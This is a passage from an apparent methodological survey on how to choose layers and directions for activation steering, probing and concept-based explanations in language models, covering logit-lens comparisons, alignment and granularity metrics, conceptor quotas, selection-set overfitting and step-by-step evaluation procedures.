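Among 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf found 10 where steering worked but the lens could not decode the answer, and 3 where the lens could decode it but steering failed. Nadaf had expected many cases of the second kind. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens's highest accuracy was 0.056, at layer 32. The average steering accuracy over the eight templates was lower, at 0.665. Steering generally worked best at early layers, often 20 or more layers before those where the lens could read the answer.

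The two measurements aren't fully comparable. For most tasks, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. A continuation such as "the city of Paris" would count as a success for steering but not for the lens. Layer 32 is also this model's last layer, where the lens reads the model's own output, so the 0.056 means that the unsteered model seldom ranked the answer's first token among its top ten. It is weak evidence about whether the model had learned the capital.

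Nadaf also tried a more flexible decoder, a small neural network, and compared it with a copy trained on shuffled answers. The network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The comparison mattered for naming an object's colour. The network put the correct colour in its top ten for 82 to 88 per cent of objects, but the shuffled copy did at least as well, because there are so few colours that a list of common ones nearly always includes the correct one.

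Billa's and Nadaf's results are easier to reconcile given that their vectors do different things. Billa's vector encodes a particular answer, such as "9", and few layers remain to transform it, so it has to point in a direction that the output matrix maps to "9". A function vector seems to encode an instruction, such as "name the capital", which the remaining layers apply to the country in the prompt. Nadaf found support for this by applying the output matrix to the function vectors, which gave mostly meaningless tokens even for tasks with a steering accuracy above 0.90.

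The studies also used different steering strengths. Billa's main tests add the difference of means once, while Nadaf tried multiples from 0.5 to 5 at each layer and kept the best. Steering at early layers might have worked in Billa's setting with a larger multiple. Low lens accuracy at a layer is therefore evidence against steering towards a particular word there with an ordinary difference of means, but it doesn't rule out steering towards a task or from an earlier layer.

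### Other ways to rank the layers

The lens decodes the answer, but most selection rules measure how the positive and negative examples are arranged. In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues used d′ along the steering direction to choose a layer in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the metric picked the best layer for each of five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. The examples in these sets differ in the answer that steering is meant to change, which favours a separation metric.

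They also used the concept score of a token that the model generates to predict whether steering would succeed on each example. This worked on datasets with a high d′, and the predictions were better at layers where d′ was higher. Liu's probe gave no such help with steering on individual medical questions, but its classes were poorly separated, so the two results are compatible. Evaluators should expect the score to predict steering success on single inputs only where the groups are clearly separated, and should check the predictions on held-out examples.

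Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use the agreement between pairs of examples instead. At each layer, they take the difference between the activations of a positive and a negative prompt at the last prompt token, before the model starts its reply. They scale every difference to length 1 and average the cosine over all pairs of differences:

$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j.$$

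This *prompt-boundary alignment* is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. For large $N$, its square root is roughly the length of the mean of the scaled differences, which equals their average cosine with that mean. An alignment of 0.25 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. Braun's most steerable datasets are at about this level, judging by the figures in his thesis.

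Robertson and colleagues studied 20 concepts in each of three models. For each concept, an automatic search tried combinations of layer and steering strength, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points. In most of these cases, alignment measured at the end of the prompt and alignment measured over the reply varied across layers in unrelated ways. An evaluator can check for this before steering and search more layers if she finds it.

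Alignment can also be low for two reasons, which the same data can separate. The differences may point in different directions even for one question, because the prompts are inconsistent, or they may align within each question but change direction between questions. Robertson and colleagues call the alignment within questions divided by the overall alignment the concept's *granularity*. If the alignment is 0.6 within questions and 0.2 overall, the granularity is 3, and a single average direction combines many different ones. Higher granularity correlated with a lower best score (−0.46) and a longer search (0.44). Better prompts can fix inconsistency within a question, but they are unlikely to help when the direction depends on the question.

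Their results also make it harder to compare concepts at a fixed layer. Braun and *AXBENCH* steered at only one or two fixed layers per model, so some concepts that seemed hard to steer may have needed a different layer or steering strength.

Another candidate comes from *conceptors*, which represent a concept by many directions with different weights. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compute the variance $r_j$ of the pooled positive and negative activations along each of their $d$ principal components. Each component gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the average weight is the *quota*:

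$$q = \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{r_j}{r_j + \lambda}.$$

Across layers, the quota correlated positively with the AUROC of trained probes in all 30 combinations of five models and six text-classification datasets. But Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that it isn't a reliable rule for choosing probe layers, and a small calculation supports them. If two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 as in their experiment, the weights are 0.99 and 0.5 and the quota is 0.745. If a later layer doubled all the activations, the variances would be 4 and 0.04 and the quota would be 0.90, although the examples would be just as separable as before. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so quota and probe accuracy could rise together without either explaining the other.

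A rule that picks a good layer on one set of prompts can also pick a different layer when the same prompts are reworded. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested LayerNavigator, a method that scores each layer by how well the positives and negatives separate and how consistently the pairs agree. Its choice was usually close to the best layer on the original inputs, but it often moved, sometimes a long way, when they reworded the inputs. The rewording was designed to defeat steering, so everyday rephrasing may have less effect. Testing with reworded prompts takes little work, however, and a layer that the rule still picks is a safer choice than one with a slightly higher score.

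### Why the test set can't choose the layer

Even with a perfect metric for ranking layers, the chosen layer needs to be checked on examples that weren't used in the ranking. Suppose an evaluator tests each of 256 settings (32 layers at 8 strengths) on 20 prompts, and every setting has a true success rate of 50 per cent. If the results are independent, the best setting will typically succeed on about 16 prompts, and she may report a success rate of 80 per cent. On 20 new prompts, the same setting would succeed on about 10. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

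The same caution applies to Nadaf's figures, which are the best over all layers and strengths. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.880 and 0.056, and choosing the lens's best layer inflates its figure too. But a result just above the 0.10 threshold could fall below it on new prompts. Robertson and colleagues wrote separate questions for computing the directions and evaluating the steering. If the search also uses the evaluation questions, the final figure should come from a third set.

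### Steps that every evaluation shares

The procedure starts the same way whether the evaluator wants to detect a concept, explain a decision or change the model's behaviour.

1. She writes down the purpose, the measure that will decide between candidates, and any limits that a candidate must meet. She also decides which layers to leave out, such as the final one. The report should include these choices and any later changes to them.
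2. She divides the examples into a fitting set, a selection set and a test set. Matched pairs, texts on the same topic and prompts from the same template stay in the same set. If she has too few examples for three sets, she can use cross-validation, provided she repeats the whole selection inside each training fold. She reports the size of each set and how she divided the examples.
3. On the fitting set, she computes a difference of means and a regularized classifier at every layer, or every few layers in a deep network, with each way of pooling tokens that she is prepared to use. The split-half cosine decides which directions are stable enough to keep. She reports how many candidates she started with and how many she dropped.
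4. On the selection set, she measures the AUROC of each candidate, and d′ where the AUROC is close to 1. Candidates that perform about as well as the best all go through to the next stage. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011, so a rival with 0.96 isn't clearly better. The report should show the whole curve over layers and the score of an input-only baseline, such as word counts.

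In Klein's comparison, this stage would have eliminated few of the encodings for one of the models, so most of the choice comes afterwards.

### Detecting a concept

A detector's score needs to respond to the concept on the inputs the detector will receive, so the evaluator starts with controls on the selection set. She edits the likely correlates and measures how far the score moves, computes the AUROC on examples where the concept and a correlate disagree, and tries data from another source. She drops any candidate that falls outside the limits she set in advance, even if it has the highest overall AUROC.

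The best of the remaining combinations of layer and encoding is the one with the highest detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Suppose a company wants to flag toxic messages and accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones. It also requires that quoting a slur in a harmless message move the score by at most 0.2 of the gap in score between toxic and harmless messages.

| Candidate | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Shift from a quoted slur |
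|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, mean over tokens | 0.970 | 62% | 0.10 |
| Layer 18, mean over tokens | 0.974 | 66% | 0.45 |
| Layer 18, maximum over tokens | 0.968 | 71% | 0.60 |

The evaluator should choose layer 12. If 62 per cent is too low for the company, she needs to add better training examples, such as harmless messages that quote slurs, before she considers raising the limit. A pooling method between the mean and the maximum, which emphasizes the highest-scoring tokens, may also catch short insults with fewer false alarms.

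Before she uses the test set, she reads the highest-scoring harmless messages and the lowest-scoring toxic ones in the selection set. Splitting each score into contributions from tokens or latents may reveal a correlate that none of the controls covered. If she changes the encoding, she repeats the comparison on the selection set. She then fixes the threshold and evaluates once on the test set.

The report should give the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold, the precision at the expected share of toxic messages, results on data from other sources, and the error rates for groups of people who don't fit the usual correlation. It doesn't need to show that the model uses the direction unless it claims this.

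### Explaining a decision

An explanation needs a direction that aligns with the concept and that the model uses, so candidate directions must first pass the same controls as a detector. After that, the evaluator can't use separation to choose which layers to examine, as Huang and Chang's counting network showed. Instead, the evaluator can swap whole activation vectors between selection inputs with and without the concept, and keep the layers and tokens where the swap changes the output.

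At each of these, she computes the concept's contribution to the output, using the difference of means as the direction of change and the same baseline throughout. The deciding check is an intervention on the input whose decision she wants to explain. She replaces that input's concept score with the average score of inputs without the concept, runs the rest of the network, and compares the change in the output with the change that control directions of similar size produce.

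Results may differ between layers, as they did for the "cross" vectors, and the evaluator shouldn't keep only the layer whose results are easiest to explain. If she needs one layer for a figure, she should choose it by the average effect of the swaps on the selection inputs, before she looks at the decision in question. A layer where the concept score rises most steeply, such as the belief point in the graphs of Palit and colleagues, is a sensible place to start tracing how the score arises, but the score may affect the output at a different layer.

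The researcher reports the concept's contribution and the intervention's effect at every layer she examined, including those with no effect or the opposite sign. If layers disagree and she can't explain why, she concludes that the concept's influence on this decision is unclear. To make a claim about a class of decisions, she tests it on inputs from the test set, with the layers and directions already fixed.

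### Changing behaviour

For steering, the evaluator uses the scores that take little compute to choose which layers to search. Prompt-boundary alignment and d′ along the difference of means apply to most concepts, and the logit lens is useful when the goal is a particular next word. She also includes a few early layers that these scores rank low, because a vector that works like an instruction may work best there.

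She then tries the shortlisted layers at several strengths on the selection prompts. She chooses the setting with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that do an acceptable level of damage to unrelated text, since the setting with the largest effect overall is often also the one that disrupts the model most. For example, if one setting produces the behaviour in 60 per cent of replies without harming answers to ordinary questions, and another produces it in 75 per cent but makes many replies incoherent, she should choose the first. She also checks the neighbouring layers and strengths, because a setting that works only at one exact combination is more likely to be a lucky result.

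She compares the steered and unsteered replies to every selection prompt and counts how many moved the wrong way. As a control, she does the same with random directions of the same size. Then she rewords the prompts and repeats the comparison at the chosen setting. If the effect disappears, she repeats the selection with more varied examples.

She runs the test prompts only after fixing the layer, direction and strength. If the result disappoints her and she resumes the search, those prompts have become selection data, and she needs new ones for the final evaluation.

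A researcher who steers a model should report the layers and strengths she searched, the effect on the test prompts with a confidence interval, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, the damage to unrelated tasks and the effect of random directions. She should also report how well it works to ask for the behaviour in the prompt, because in *AXBENCH* prompting steered far better than the difference of means did.
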